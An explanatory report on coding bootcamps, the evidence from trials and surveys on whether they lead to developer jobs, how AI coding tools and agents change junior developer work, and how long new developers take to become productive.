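# Coding bootcamps, AI coding tools and the need for computer science training in junior developer jobs

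## What are coding bootcamps, junior developer jobs and AI coding tools?

A coding bootcamp is an intensive course, usually three to six months long, that teaches practical programming to people who want a first job as a software developer. Few students have worked as programmers or studied computer science. A junior developer is anyone in a first or entry-level developer job, whatever their training. Bootcamps mainly teach application development, which means building web, mobile and business software with existing languages, frameworks and online services. Since 2021, AI tools have been writing part of that code, and developers can give the newest ones a whole feature to write. These tools have intensified an old debate about whether people who build applications need the theory taught in a computer science degree, and started a newer one about how many beginners employers still want.

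### The bootcamp model

Coding bootcamps began in the United States in 2011, according to ITU's *Coding bootcamps* (2016), a report from the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Companies throughout the economy wanted more developers, and university courses were slow to supply people who could start work at once. IT professionals had already been taking short, intensive courses for years to learn a new programming language or earn a certificate, but bootcamps took people with little or no coding experience. Most courses lasted 12 to 24 weeks, though some schools in Africa offered courses that lasted a year or two and included lessons in running a business.

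*Coding Bootcamps for Youth Employment*, a World Bank study of courses in Colombia, Lebanon and Kenya by Mulas, Paradi-Guilford and colleagues, describes bootcamps as fast, intense training in which students learn by doing and the curriculum follows what employers want. *Technology Apprenticeships and Labor Market Outcomes* (Jabbari, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) adds competitive selection to the description. The strictness of selection varies a good deal. LaunchCode, the American non-profit studied in that paper, tests applicants on problem-solving and expects them to have about 15 hours a week free. The Nairobi course in the World Bank study set coding challenges for applicants, while the one in Medellín, Colombia, required no previous study. These differences matter when judging results, because a school that admits only people who pass a programming test starts with promising students.

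Bootcamps' links to employers influence which languages they teach. Students in Medellín learned Ruby, while students in Nairobi learned Python and Android development. LaunchCode teaches JavaScript and then either Java or C#, and its graduates can go on to a paid apprenticeship of 12 to 52 weeks with a local firm. The course is free because part of what the firms pay for apprentices covers the cost of teaching.

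Most American students pay tuition. In-person courses lasted 14.4 weeks on average in a 2018 industry survey that Jabbari and colleagues cite, and average tuition a couple of years later was $14,214. General Assembly's *2026 Catalog* (2026) lists a price of $16,450 for 12 weeks full-time or 32 weeks part-time. George Washington University's *Software Engineering Bootcamp* takes 15 weeks full-time or 45 part-time, and its page shows two prices, $14,900 and $9,900. Fees are much lower elsewhere. The Beirut course in the World Bank study charged $100 with a subsidy, and the Nairobi school cut its fee from $2,500 to $1,200.

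The tuition average comes from the *2020 Coding Bootcamp Alumni Outcomes & Demographics Report* (Eggleston, 2021), which also gives the fullest picture of who attends bootcamps. Eggleston surveyed 3,043 graduates of 101 schools for Course Report, a website that covers the bootcamp industry. The average respondent was 31 and had about seven years of work experience. About 73% already held a bachelor's degree or higher, as did 76% of those who graduated in 2020. Only 5% of the 2020 graduates had studied computer science, compared with 15% who had studied business and public administration. More than half of all respondents had taught themselves some programming before the course.

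So bootcamp graduates without a computer science degree usually have a degree in another subject. A typical graduate is changing careers after university and several years of office work, and their success is weak evidence of how an 18-year-old with no other training would do. The survey is also old, and because it reached people through the schools' own alumni networks, it leaves out everyone who dropped out, as well as those who chose not to answer.

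### A bootcamp syllabus beside a degree syllabus

General Assembly's software engineering bootcamp, as the company described it in February 2026, has 420 hours of instruction, made up of 119 hours of lectures and 301 hours of projects that become a portfolio to show employers. Students start with web pages, move on to servers and databases, learn a framework such as React (ready-made code for building the visible part of a web application), and finish by building their own application and putting it online. They also learn Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code and merging the work of several people. The course includes some computer science theory, the general principles a degree teaches, but for a narrow purpose. The catalogue introduces linked lists and trees, two basic ways of arranging data, as structures "encountered in technical interview situations".

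The usual reference for computer science degrees is *Computer Science Curricula 2023* (2024), joint guidelines from three professional bodies, ACM, IEEE-CS and AAAI. The chapter on content, ACM's *Introduction to Knowledge Model* (2024), divides the subject into 17 areas and sets out 270 classroom hours of material that every graduate must know. The guidelines' degree plans go beyond this minimum, with 8 to 16 computer science courses of about 40 hours each, or 320 to 640 classroom hours.

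| Subject | General Assembly bootcamp | Required classroom hours in the ACM guidelines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics and statistics | Not listed | 55 |
| Programming fundamentals | Taught from the first unit | 43 |
| Algorithms and data structures | Linked lists, trees, and how running time grows with the size of the input | 32 |
| Computer architecture, operating systems and networks | Not listed | 24 |
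| Databases | Storing and modelling data for web applications | 10 |
| Software engineering | Git, pair programming and group projects | 6 |
| Web, mobile and other platforms | The main content of all four units | 4 |

The two syllabuses count hours differently. ACM counts only class teaching and expects students to practise in their own time, so its 270 hours are better compared with the bootcamp's 119 lecture hours than with the bootcamp's full 420. The four hours for platforms understate what many degree students learn, since students can choose further courses in web or mobile development. Even so, the two syllabuses have nearly opposite emphases. A student could meet the degree minimum with very little practice in building a web application, and a bootcamp student can finish without a lesson on operating systems.

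The guidelines have an applications development track, which builds on a general software track that includes algorithms. The people who designed the degree therefore regard some theory as groundwork for building applications. How much of that theory developers use at work is an empirical question.

### One small feature, from request to release

A typical task for a junior developer with this training might be adding online cancellation to the booking website of a chain of dental clinics. The clinics' managers want patients to be able to cancel up to 24 hours before an appointment. A team leader gives the developer the request as a ticket, which is a short written description of the work.

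The site already lets patients move an appointment, and the code for that does nearly the same job, so the developer spends most of the first morning finding and reading it and working out how the site stores times. The ticket does not cover what should happen to the freed slot. The developer learns that receptionists ring people on a waiting list, so the receptionists will need an alert.

The developer then writes the code, adding a button to the page and server code that checks the 24-hour rule, marks the appointment as cancelled and alerts reception. Much of this is adapted from the existing code for moving appointments. The developer also writes automated tests, which are small programs that check the behaviour of the main one. They check that a cancellation 25 hours ahead goes through and one 23 hours ahead fails, including on the weekend when the clocks change.

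The developer then submits the work as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues read before it joins the shared code. A senior colleague spots a serious security flaw. The server checks that the visitor has logged in but not that the appointment belongs to them, so any logged-in visitor could cancel a stranger's appointment by changing a number in the web address. The developer fixes the flaw and adds a test for it, and the team releases the feature. Two days later a receptionist complains of duplicate alerts, which are caused by patients pressing the button twice. The developer reproduces the fault, fixes it and goes through review again.

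Perhaps a third of this work was writing new code. The rest was reading, asking questions, checking and fixing. A good part of what the developer learned came from the senior colleague's comment.

### Three stages of AI coding tools

The first AI coding tools completed lines of code. GitHub Copilot, which appeared in 2021, predicts the next few lines as a developer types, much as a phone predicts the next word. On the cancellation feature, it speeds up writing the code and the repetitive parts of the tests, but it helps little with working out what to write.

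Chat tools such as ChatGPT followed in late 2022. A developer can paste in the code for moving appointments and ask how it works, request a draft of the 24-hour rule, or paste in an error message and ask for the cause. Chat tools can therefore also help with reading, testing and fixing code, and with review if someone pastes in the finished change and asks for faults. But the developer has to choose what to paste, run the result and tell the tool what happened. Line completion and chat tools are both AI coding assistants, which suggest or explain code while a person does the writing.

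A coding agent needs much less of this help. It is an AI system with access to the project's files and a developer's commands, so it can plan a change, write it, run the tests, read the failures and try again. For the dental clinics' ticket, an agent can find the relevant code, write the feature and its tests, open the pull request and revise it after comments. A second agent can do a first review and has a good chance of catching the security hole, because that kind of mistake is common and well documented. An agent can also trace the duplicate alerts after release.

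In *The future of jobs in the software industry*, an article from the University of Waterloo in Canada, Smith describes agents as starting to coordinate multi-step tasks across different tools. By late 2026, agents can do more than this. The strongest often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and the cancellation feature is a small task by comparison.

An agent cannot learn from the files that the receptionists ring the waiting list, because nobody wrote it down. It can ask or guess, but someone who knows the clinics has to supply the answer. A junior developer in their first week would not have known this either. Someone at the company also has to take responsibility for the change once patients are using it.

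*2025 Year in Review* (McGee, 2026) reports that bootcamps rapidly added AI to their teaching during 2025, including "vibe coding", in which a person describes the software they want and an AI writes it. General Assembly sells a 32-hour course under that name for $2,950. In March 2026, the company introduced a sequence of shorter courses to replace its single bootcamp, according to *A Look at General Assembly's New AI Software Engineering Pathway* (McGee, 2026), so the 420-hour syllabus may be among the last of its kind there.

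Other providers have left the business. Nemecek lists eight organisations that closed, paused or stopped taking applications between 2023 and the end of 2024. The best known is 2U, an online education company, which said in *A New Chapter in Tech Training at 2U* (Norden, 2024) that it would replace its bootcamps with shorter, cheaper courses. In bankruptcy papers that Higher Ed Dive quotes, Norden attributed the falling demand for 2U's bootcamps to a drop in entry-level technology jobs and the rapid adoption of AI. Higher Ed Dive also points to the debt 2U took on to buy other companies. A firm's account of its own failure is weak evidence about AI, and much of what people say about bootcamps and coding tools has a similar problem.

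### Telling an effect from a difference

If half of a bootcamp's graduates find software jobs, that figure doesn't show how many would have found one anyway. The students chose to apply, the school chose whom to admit, and some of those admitted left early. Researchers call this selection, meaning a difference between groups that existed beforehand and is easy to mistake for an effect. Graduate surveys are especially prone to it, as Jabbari and colleagues point out, because they rely on self-reports and have no comparison group. Studies of AI tools have the same problem, since the developers who adopt a new tool first may already be faster than others.

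A randomised trial deals with selection by deciding by lot who gets a programme or tool. The people who get it and those who don't should then be alike on average in talent, motivation and everything else, including things nobody measured. If the two groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the programme or tool caused the difference. Mulas and colleagues ran a trial like this in Medellín, with 120 students in the bootcamp and 161 people in the control group.

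The intention-to-treat effect is the average effect of being offered a place on a programme, counting people who refuse the offer or drop out. Suppose a school offers places by lottery to 100 of 200 applicants, and 70 of the 100 attend. A year later, 40 of the 100 people who were offered a place have software jobs, compared with 30 of the 100 who were not. The intention-to-treat effect is 10 percentage points. If the offer had no effect on the 30 people who turned it down, and nobody attended without an offer, the average effect on those who attended is 10 divided by 0.7, or about 14 percentage points.

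Now suppose that 35 of the 70 who attended have jobs. Comparing their 50% with the 30% in the other group would give an effect of 20 points, which is too high. The people who stayed away had poorer prospects from the start (only 5 of the 30 found jobs), so leaving them out makes the course look more effective than it is.

Training programs often don't admit applicants at random, so researchers need a substitute for random assignment. Jabbari and colleagues used applicants' scores on LaunchCode's entrance exam, which influenced who got in, to estimate the effect of acceptance. This method works only if the scores are related to later jobs and pay solely through their effect on admission. That is hard to guarantee because the exam tests problem-solving, a skill employers pay for whether or not an applicant takes the course.

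## Does a bootcamp get people into software jobs?

Some courses have helped people into technology jobs, but the gains in the best studies are much smaller than bootcamps' own figures suggest. In a trial in Argentina and Colombia, being offered a bootcamp place raised women's chances of having a job that involves coding by about 7 percentage points. A trial in Medellín found no effect on employment. Bootcamps usually cite a placement rate, the share of graduates who have a job by a set date. They generally report rates of 60% to 100%, according to Mulas and colleagues.

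### What goes into a placement rate

Suppose 100 people start a bootcamp and 80 finish. Six months later the school surveys the 80 graduates, and 60 reply. Of those 60, 30 work as developers. Another 15 have other paid work, such as the job they held before the course or a few hours a week as a teaching assistant at the school. The last 15 have no job, and 5 of them say they aren't looking for one. The school can calculate several placement rates from these answers.

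| Who counts as placed | Who counts in the total | Placement rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anyone with paid work | Graduates who replied and want a job | 45 of 55, or 82% |
| Anyone with paid work | Graduates who replied | 45 of 60, or 75% |
| Developers | Graduates who replied | 30 of 60, or 50% |
| Developers | All graduates | 30 of 80, or 38% |
| Developers | Everyone who started | 30 of 100, or 30% |

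The arithmetic is correct in every row. The rates in the last two rows are probably too low, because they assume that nobody who failed to reply became a developer. If all 20 graduates who didn't reply had developer jobs, the rate for graduates would be 50 of 80, or 63%. But graduates who got developer jobs are more likely to reply, so the true rate is probably nearer the low end. A prospective student who sees only "82%" can't tell any of this.

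BloomTech, a for-profit American school formerly called Lambda School, is the best documented case of a bootcamp whose published job-placement rates differed from its internal ones. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer lending, investigated it because most of its students paid through income-share agreements, which charged nothing up front. A graduate who earned more than $50,000 a year in a related job paid 17% of their income until they had made 24 monthly payments or paid $30,000.

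According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2024), BloomTech claimed on its website between 2017 and 2019 that employers hired 86% of its students within six months. From 2019 it claimed at least 71%. Its private reports to investors, which used more accurate methods, consistently gave a rate closer to 50%, and about 30% in the first half of 2021 for 2020 graduates. The chief executive, Austen Allred, tweeted that one cohort had reached 100%, then acknowledged in a private message that the sample was one student.

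Income-share agreements are meant to prevent this by making a school wait for a share of its graduates' wages, which gives it a strong reason to find them jobs. BloomTech advertised that "We don't get paid until you do," but it sold many of the agreements to investors soon after students signed them, typically for $7,000 to $10,000 each. These early sales brought in far more than graduates' payments on the agreements it kept. The company recognised internally that it could become profitable by enrolling more students each month while placing fewer than half of them in jobs.

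The CFPB banned BloomTech from consumer lending permanently and Allred from student lending for ten years. It fined Allred $100,000 and BloomTech $64,235, having cut the company's fine from $5 million because it couldn't pay. Both accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested the evidence. The case also can't be used to estimate how common inflated placement rates are, because it covers only one school, which a regulator singled out.

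A true placement rate of 50% could still be a large improvement for BloomTech's students if hardly any of them would have become developers on their own. The school said in 2020 that nearly half its students had no degree or professional accreditation, and it recruited people from restaurant, shop and temporary work. A placement rate does set an upper limit on how much a course helped, since a course that places 30% of its students can't have raised their chances by more than 30 percentage points.

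High employment rates can be just as hard to interpret. In the Nairobi course that Mulas and colleagues followed, 12 of 16 students had jobs within six months of finishing, up from one at the start. But nine of the 16 were about to complete a degree or other formal course when the bootcamp began, so they would have entered the job market anyway.

### The Medellín trial

Few studies of coding bootcamps use a comparison group. Bootcamps produced about 66,000 graduates worldwide in 2023, but *Bridging Skills and Employment* (Freund, Novella and Rosas, 2025), a review for the Inter-American Development Bank, identified only five impact evaluations of them. In the earliest, the Medellín trial, 73% of the trainees had jobs at the follow-up, about the same share as in the control group.

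The course ran for 12 weeks in 2016, with six classes of 20 students. Applicants had to be between 18 and 28, live in the city and know how to use a computer. About four in five were out of work at the start, and two-thirds had some education beyond secondary school. Mulas and colleagues compared 119 trainees with 160 controls. They had job information for 239 people six to seven months after the course ended.

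The researchers estimated that the course raised the chance of having a job by 0.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.5 points. The standard error measures how much the estimate could vary by chance, and here it implies a plausible range from a fall of about 10 points to a gain of about 11. So the trial can't distinguish a useless course from a fairly good one. The researchers calculated that it could reliably detect only an effect of 13 points or more. They also found no significant effect on job satisfaction or benefits.

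The comparison was also less random than it should have been. Applicants had little time to decide, and some classrooms were far from their homes, so 140 people turned down a place. The organisers then offered those places to people in the control group, in random order. Anyone who refused ended up in neither group. The trainees had therefore all accepted a place, while the control group included an unknown number of people who would have refused one. Mulas and colleagues call their main estimate an intention-to-treat effect, but a true intention-to-treat estimate would have kept the people who refused in the treatment group.

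It is unclear which way this biased the result. People who could set aside other commitments for a three-month course may have had unusually poor job prospects or been unusually motivated. Those who refused were similar to everyone else in age, education and work history, which is somewhat reassuring.

The course had other problems. Thieves robbed several trainees at the training centres in the first weeks, instructors came and went, and the provider did not fully deliver the planned teaching of social and emotional skills. Many trainees were students who went back to their studies afterwards. The course was a first attempt in a city with no established bootcamps, and a better-run one might have helped trainees more.

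The tables in Mulas and colleagues' study don't support the more hopeful claims in their summary. The researchers write that bootcamps may improve access to high-quality jobs, may help poorer people start businesses, and seem to help students finish courses they have already begun. But none of the average effects is statistically significant once they adjust for the number of outcomes they tested. The figures for high-quality jobs are also unusable, because the coefficients are identical to those for starting a business. At least one of the two tables must be wrong, and there is no way to tell which.

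### Women in Buenos Aires and Bogotá

A 2019 trial in Argentina and Colombia was larger and had a cleaner design. Its public registration, *Coding Bootcamps for Female Digital Employment* (Aramburu, 2020), describes a part-time, 170-hour course over four months, with training in applying for jobs and access to a job bank. A computer picked 402 women at random to receive a place and a scholarship worth 60% to 80% of the fee. Another 401 eligible applicants formed the control group.

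Of the 402 women, 283 enrolled and 241 finished. Freund and colleagues report that the offer improved women's coding skills and, two to five months after the course, had raised their chance of having a job with coding tasks by 6.7 percentage points. That was a 28% increase, which implies that about 24% of the control group had such jobs. But the offer also reduced the chance of having any job by 7.2 points and had no significant effect on earnings.

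One explanation, which Freund and colleagues suggest for studies of this kind, is that trainees turn down available work while they hold out for a technology job. If so, the loss might disappear within a year, but a follow-up of two to five months is too short to show whether it does.

Aramburu, Goicoechea and Mobarak (2021), who ran the trial, put more weight on the kind of work women found than on the fall in overall employment. Technology jobs were more likely than others to offer flexible hours and work from home, and women in them were more satisfied, so the researchers interpret the results as an improvement in job quality. They also report that the course made women's employment more resilient in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Their abstract doesn't mention the fall in overall employment, so reading it alone would give too favorable an impression of the results.

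However, the effect of attending a bootcamp is probably larger than 6.7 points. About a third of the control group enrolled in a different coding bootcamp, so the trial partly compared one bootcamp with another. The offer of a place raised the share of women who attended any bootcamp from roughly 33% to 70%, assuming that none of those who turned it down went elsewhere. If the other bootcamps were equally good, the effect of attending one would be 6.7 divided by 0.37, or about 18 points. This estimate is rough and depends on both assumptions.

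Most of the women already had jobs and a university education. In that respect they are more like typical American bootcamp students than like the unemployed young people in Medellín.

The effects were smaller in a Peruvian trial that Freund and colleagues also review. The government offered about 400 hours of free online training in web development, mobile apps, data analysis or digital marketing, and 60% of those who received a place completed it. The offer raised the chance of an entry-level technology job by 1.2 percentage points, and of a formal high-skilled job by 1.5 points, according to official records for the nine months after training. On average it had no effect on formal employment or income. The records leave out informal work and freelancing, which may matter for people starting out in web development.

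### LaunchCode and the entrance exam

Much of the American research concerns LaunchCode, where Jabbari and colleagues used entrance exam scores as an instrumental variable, a substitute for a lottery. They estimated how much a higher score raised the chance of admission and how much more the higher scorers went on to earn, then attributed the difference in earnings to admission.

Jabbari and colleagues estimated that, four years after the course started, admission had raised income by $8,831 a year. To illustrate the method with invented numbers, suppose a higher score raises the chance of admission by 20 percentage points, and people with the higher score later earn $1,766 a year more. Dividing $1,766 by 0.2 gives an estimated effect of admission of $8,830 a year.

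If $1,000 of the gap exists because employers pay more for problem-solving skills, only $766 comes from admission, and the estimated effect falls to $3,830. The division multiplies any error in the gap by five.

Jabbari and colleagues defend using the exam score as an instrument by arguing that most applicants had moderate scores, and that a decent score alone wouldn't get many of them a technology job. They also adjust for earlier income, education and other characteristics. But even a small error in the argument would change the result a great deal.

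The Wu-Hausman test, which the LaunchCode study also cites as evidence that its instrument is valid, can't show this because it assumes the instrument is valid. The test compares the instrumental-variable estimate with the one an ordinary regression would give. If exam scores affected pay directly, the instrument would be invalid, but the two estimates would still differ and LaunchCode's data would pass the test.

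Oddly, admission to LaunchCode appears to have raised income without raising employment in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). At three years, people who were admitted were 7.8 percentage points less likely to have a STEM job. The definition of a STEM job may be part of the reason. Jabbari and colleagues count a job as STEM if the employer is in the industry group "professional, scientific and technical services", which excludes a developer at a bank or hospital but includes a receptionist at a law firm. LaunchCode could therefore have put many people into developer jobs that this measure misses. It is also possible that the exam selected people who would have earned more anyway, and the data can't show which explanation is right.

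The $8,831 estimate is also imprecise. It is statistically significant only at the 10% level, which chance alone would reach one time in ten if admission had no effect. With two outcomes measured at six follow-up dates, about one of the twelve results should reach that level by chance. The analysis also covers only 2,141 of the 14,022 people in LaunchCode's records, mainly because it required four years of complete data on income and employment.

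In a second analysis, Jabbari and colleagues compared people who completed different amounts of LaunchCode's programme with applicants it had rejected. They weighted the groups to match on exam score, education, previous income, hours of earlier coding practice and several other characteristics. After four years, people who had finished only the course earned $3,375 a year more than similar rejected applicants, and people who had also finished an apprenticeship earned $6,710 more. Both groups were about 3 percentage points more likely to have a STEM job.

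These smaller figures are easier to believe, but they don't fit well with the first estimate. The estimated average effect on everyone LaunchCode admitted, including those who dropped out, is $8,831. That should be lower than the effect on the most successful group, which is estimated at $6,710. The two methods weight applicants differently, so the estimates don't necessarily contradict each other, but the mismatch is another reason not to rely on the larger one.

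The second analysis can't rule out selection either. Finishing 20 weeks of evening classes after work takes persistence, and employers who chose apprentices saw things in interviews that no dataset records. Some of the $6,710 probably reflects who became an apprentice rather than the effect of the apprenticeship. The gains also differed by gender. Women and non-binary people who finished an apprenticeship earned $14,230 more than women and non-binary applicants who didn't get in, while among men there was hardly any difference.

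An earlier study of LaunchCode by Jabbari and other colleagues, based on a survey of about 1,000 applicants, found that admission increased both earnings and the chance of a STEM job. The later study, which used employment records instead of people's own reports, confirmed only the gain in earnings. Some respondents who reported having STEM jobs may have been developers in other industries, in which case the survey was more accurate about STEM jobs.

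### Training with an employer at the end

LaunchCode's apprentices had an employer waiting for them, and several other programmes have tried something similar. Jabbari and colleagues summarise two randomised trials of training designed around the needs of particular industries. Both included Per Scholas, a New York non-profit that trains people for IT support jobs. One, with 1,014 people at three providers, found gains in employment and earnings. The other, with 2,564 people at four providers, found higher earnings after three years.

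These results pool Per Scholas, which trained people for IT support, with organisations that trained people for fields such as health care and manufacturing. IT support involves little programming. The trials are good evidence that short training with close links to employers can raise pay, but much weaker evidence on whether someone can learn to build software in a few months and get a job doing it.

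A Dutch programme called Make IT Work comes closer. Students learn programming and software engineering full-time for six months at the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences, then do a paid internship. In a randomised trial described by Freund and colleagues, students did worse than the control group during the training, probably because they had stopped looking for work. Afterwards they earned €500 more and worked eight more days each month. This is the strongest evidence from a trial that retraining for software work can lead to more work and higher pay, although the training alone lasts about twice as long as most bootcamps.

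The largest effects come from Haiti, where a four-month data analysis course placed every graduate in an internship. About a year later, graduates were 34 percentage points more likely to have a job than the comparison group, and their incomes were 150% higher. The study was small and did not assign people at random, so the exact numbers may be unreliable. Of the graduates with jobs, 75% were still at the company where they had interned, which suggests that the internship mattered at least as much as the course. The programme cost about $6,000 a person.

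### Why the results differ

Local demand probably explains part of the variation. In Peru, some courses raised formal employment and income while others lowered them, and Freund and colleagues think the losses reflect weak demand for certain skills. In Chile, a government bootcamp increased the chance of having a formal job by 8 percentage points within six months of the course starting. A year after the programme, the gain remained only in the region around Santiago, the capital. These comparisons between places and courses were made after the fact, so something else could explain the differences, but it makes sense that a new web developer does better in a city with many software firms.

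Demand for developers doesn't always mean demand for bootcamp graduates. Before the Medellín course, 47% of technology companies in a local survey said they needed junior developers, but the course had no detectable effect. In Nairobi, most of the IT companies that Mulas and colleagues interviewed had barely heard of bootcamps. The companies wanted theoretical knowledge, internship experience, aptitude and soft skills, and they thought success at university was better evidence of these.

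Such doubts among employers suggest that a bootcamp may help people partly by giving them contacts and work to show, as well as teaching them to code. In *Effective and Scalable Programs to Facilitate Labor Market Transitions for Women*, Athey and Palikot (2022) tested this in Poland with two programmes for women who had some technical skills but no technology job. One gave each woman an industry mentor for four months. The other set six assignments that built up to a portfolio project, such as a working web application, and cost about $15 a person.

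Both programmes worked surprisingly well. After a year, 61% of the women with mentors had technology jobs, compared with 46% of the control group. The figures for the portfolio programme were 38% and 27%. Technology jobs here include most non-administrative jobs at technology companies as well as programming. Mentoring seems to have helped mainly by giving women contacts in the industry. It raised technology employment by 26 percentage points among women in small towns but by only 3 among those in Warsaw, who presumably were more likely to have such contacts already. The portfolio programme helped women with less than five years of work experience most.

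A typical American bootcamp charges nearly a thousand times as much as the portfolio programme. The comparison is unfair because the Polish women could already code or design, while a bootcamp has to teach beginners. But it suggests that some graduates' success comes from the portfolio and the introductions, and that people who have taught themselves to program could get much of a bootcamp's benefit for less money.

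The Polish study also measured the effect of choosing people well. Each mentor picked two candidates, and a lottery decided which of them got the mentoring. Of the women who lost the lottery, 46% had technology jobs a year later, compared with 28% of a group made up mostly of applicants whom no mentor had picked. Neither group received mentoring, and the 18-point gap between them is larger than the 15-point effect of the mentoring itself. A bootcamp with a demanding entrance test could likewise have a high placement rate even if its teaching added very little.

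A short follow-up can also make a programme look worse or better than it later proves to be. LaunchCode's estimated effect on income was minus $4,365 six months after the course began, and turned positive only at 18 months. The Dutch students also lost money before they gained it. Athey and Palikot cite a review of more than 200 evaluations of job training programmes, which found effects near zero in the short term and modest gains after two or three years. By that standard, the researchers in Medellín, Buenos Aires and Bogotá ended their follow-ups too early. In Chile, however, an early follow-up would have suggested lasting success in places where the early gains didn't last.

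Links with employers are the most promising explanation for the better results. The programmes in Haiti and the Netherlands placed people in firms, and LaunchCode's apprentices gained about twice as much income as those who only finished the course. In interviews with Jabbari and colleagues, LaunchCode students described apprenticeships that turned into permanent jobs at the same company. The Medellín course offered a demonstration day and some help with job openings. But none of these researchers gave everyone the same course and then assigned internships at random, so their results can't separate the effect of the employer link from that of the rest of the programme. Firms also choose their interns and apprentices, and a school can only offer as many places as firms will provide.

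Everyone in these studies trained before coding agents were in general use. The women in Buenos Aires and Bogotá finished their course in 2019, and LaunchCode's students had to start early enough to have four years of records by 2024. They applied to employers who still needed people to write small features and fix simple bugs, and who could expect beginners to become more useful with practice.

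## How long does a new developer take to become productive?

A new developer usually gets a first change into the shared code within about a month of starting, and matches colleagues' output after roughly three to nine months. Learning a large project well takes years. Estimates differ so much partly because people call all of these "becoming productive".

The developer who added online cancellation to the dental clinics' website made a first contribution when the feature was accepted in the third week. Ramp-up time lasts until the developer gets as much work done as established colleagues. Command of the project comes later still, when the developer can predict what else would break if the company changed how it stores appointment times.

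### New hires at Microsoft

The most detailed measurements come from Microsoft. In *Ramp-up Journey of New Hires* (2015), Rastogi, Thummalapenta and colleagues studied new developers in eight product groups, including Windows, Office and Azure, during releases between 2009 and 2014. They measured how long new developers took to make their first check-in (a change saved to the main version of the product's code) and how long they took to match the median existing employee on check-ins, lines changed and files changed.

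The researchers kept the actual times confidential and reported them as percentages of the longest time. Depending on the product group, the typical new hire matched colleagues on number of check-ins after 32% to 45% of that time, on lines changed after 45% to 81%, and on files changed after 68% to 100%. If the longest time were 12 months, for example, new hires would match colleagues on check-ins after about four to five months and on files after eight to twelve. Working across many files takes a broader understanding of the product, which may explain why this came last.

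The time developers took to make their first check-in correlated weakly, and mostly negatively, with their remaining ramp-up time, so those who started slowly didn't generally take longer to catch up afterwards.

More experienced hires took about 20% longer than entry-level hires to make a first check-in and about 22% longer to match colleagues on files changed, probably because of the work they were given. Ju, Sajnani and colleagues surveyed 37 Microsoft managers for *A Case Study of Onboarding in Software Teams* (2021), and 86% said they start junior developers on simple tasks and build up from there. Only 49% said they do so with senior developers. Senior developers may also spend more time on design and review, which check-ins don't capture.

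Most estimates in months come from what people remember or expect. Most developers in *Effective team onboarding in Agile software development* (2019) felt that onboarding, the process of settling into a new team and its code, took two to six months. People with little or no work experience generally needed at least a month more. One manager whom Ju and colleagues interviewed expected a new hire to add a feature thoughtfully after three to four months and to work independently at six. Another allowed three to nine months to become an expert in one area. These are the closest estimates available, although feeling settled or working independently isn't quite the same as matching colleagues' output.

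There is less evidence on how long developers take to master a project. *Please Turn Your Cameras On* (Rodeghero, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) cites a finding by Zhou and Mockus that programmers need at least three years to become fluent in a project. It also cites an earlier study of only four developers, who still had a shallow understanding of their projects after four months. The paper also reports that people stay less than two years on average at companies such as Amazon and Google, so many developers may leave before they become fluent. Developers can still do plenty of useful work in one part of a system without understanding the rest.

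### What takes the time

Begel and Simon, in *Struggles of New College Graduates in their First Software Development Job*, watched eight recent graduates at Microsoft for a total of 85 hours during their first six months. The graduates could program, write design specifications and persist with a difficult problem. They struggled with communication, collaboration and orienting themselves, as well as technical matters.

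Poor communication caused most of new graduates' problems, according to notes on a talk by Begel that the blog Third Bit published as *The Struggles of New Graduates* (2008). The notes also describe work that looks little like a programming course, with new developers reading far more code than they wrote and spending more time reproducing, reporting and sorting bugs than debugging them. In the paper *Novice Software Developers, All Over Again* (2008), Begel and Simon explain much of the graduates' behaviour as that of any newcomer learning how an organisation works.

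Eight people at one company are too few to show how common each problem is, but larger surveys found similar ones. Google researchers surveyed more than 3,000 new engineers for *Developer Productivity for Humans, Part 5* (He, Shen and Zhang, 2023). The main obstacles were learning a new technology, poor or missing documentation, and finding someone who knew the answer, according to a summary in DX's *Developer Onboarding and Ramp-Up Time*. Rastogi and colleagues asked new hires at Microsoft about poor documentation, and 267 of the 405 who answered said it delayed their first check-in. In most product groups, new hires thought having a mentor, asking questions and already knowing the languages and tools shortened ramp-up.

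Setting up the development software took one new Microsoft hire almost two weeks because nobody had written down the common problems. The hire was one of 267 surveyed by Rodeghero and colleagues, all of whom had started remotely during the pandemic. Some asked for less help than they would have in an office because they didn't want to send colleagues half-formed questions. At Google, the move to remote onboarding slowed ramp-up by three to six weeks. Other disruptions from the pandemic may have contributed to that delay, but it gives some idea of how much newcomers learn from having colleagues nearby.

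Neither a degree nor a bootcamp can teach how one company's code is laid out, which permissions a new hire must request or who understands the payment system. Some of the other skills are useful at any company, but universities give them less attention. In *Novice Professionals*, Begel and Simon list writing and correcting specifications, documenting the history of code, managing a large project and working with a team. Bootcamps cover some teamwork through Git and group projects. But a student project is usually small and new, and its authors are in the same room, so students get little practice at understanding code that a stranger wrote years ago.

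### Does a computer science degree make ramp-up faster?

No published study appears to compare how long bootcamp graduates and computer science graduates take to become productive. The closest work on people without the usual degree, *Towards Understanding Barriers and Mitigation Strategies of Software Engineers* (2022), covers the obstacles to entering the profession and how people overcome them. Rastogi and colleagues compared new hires by experience, and Begel and Simon observed only university graduates.

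Computer science graduates also need time to become productive. For *Listening to early career software developers*, Craig, Conrad and colleagues (2018) interviewed twenty developers with four-year computer science degrees because earlier research had found that graduates struggle with the difference between coding at university and at work. This research doesn't show whether people without the degree struggle more.

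Knowing the employer seems to help at first. *Ramp-up Journey of New Hires* (Rastogi, Thummalapenta and colleagues, 2017) found that former interns started out ahead of other new hires, and that their lead then shrank but did not disappear. Knowing the team's tools might help in the same way. A bootcamp graduate who has spent three months on React could start faster on a React project than a computer science graduate who has never used it, but the computer science graduate might adapt better when the team changes technology. Nobody seems to have tested either guess.

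Selection would also bias a simple comparison of the two groups, because employers turn down many bootcamp graduates, and the ones they hire may be unusually able or have useful experience from an earlier career.

### From first lesson to full output

These estimates, combined with the course lengths and job-search results described earlier, give a rough timeline. Its figure for the first accepted change also uses an estimate from an interviewee in *Charting a Path to Efficient Onboarding* (2024), who said newcomers take about a month on average to start contributing.

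| Stage | Likely time | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bootcamp | 3 to 6 months full-time, about 10 months for a long part-time course | ITU; George Washington University |
| Finding a job | Up to 6 months, for many of those who succeed | Mulas and colleagues, on Nairobi |
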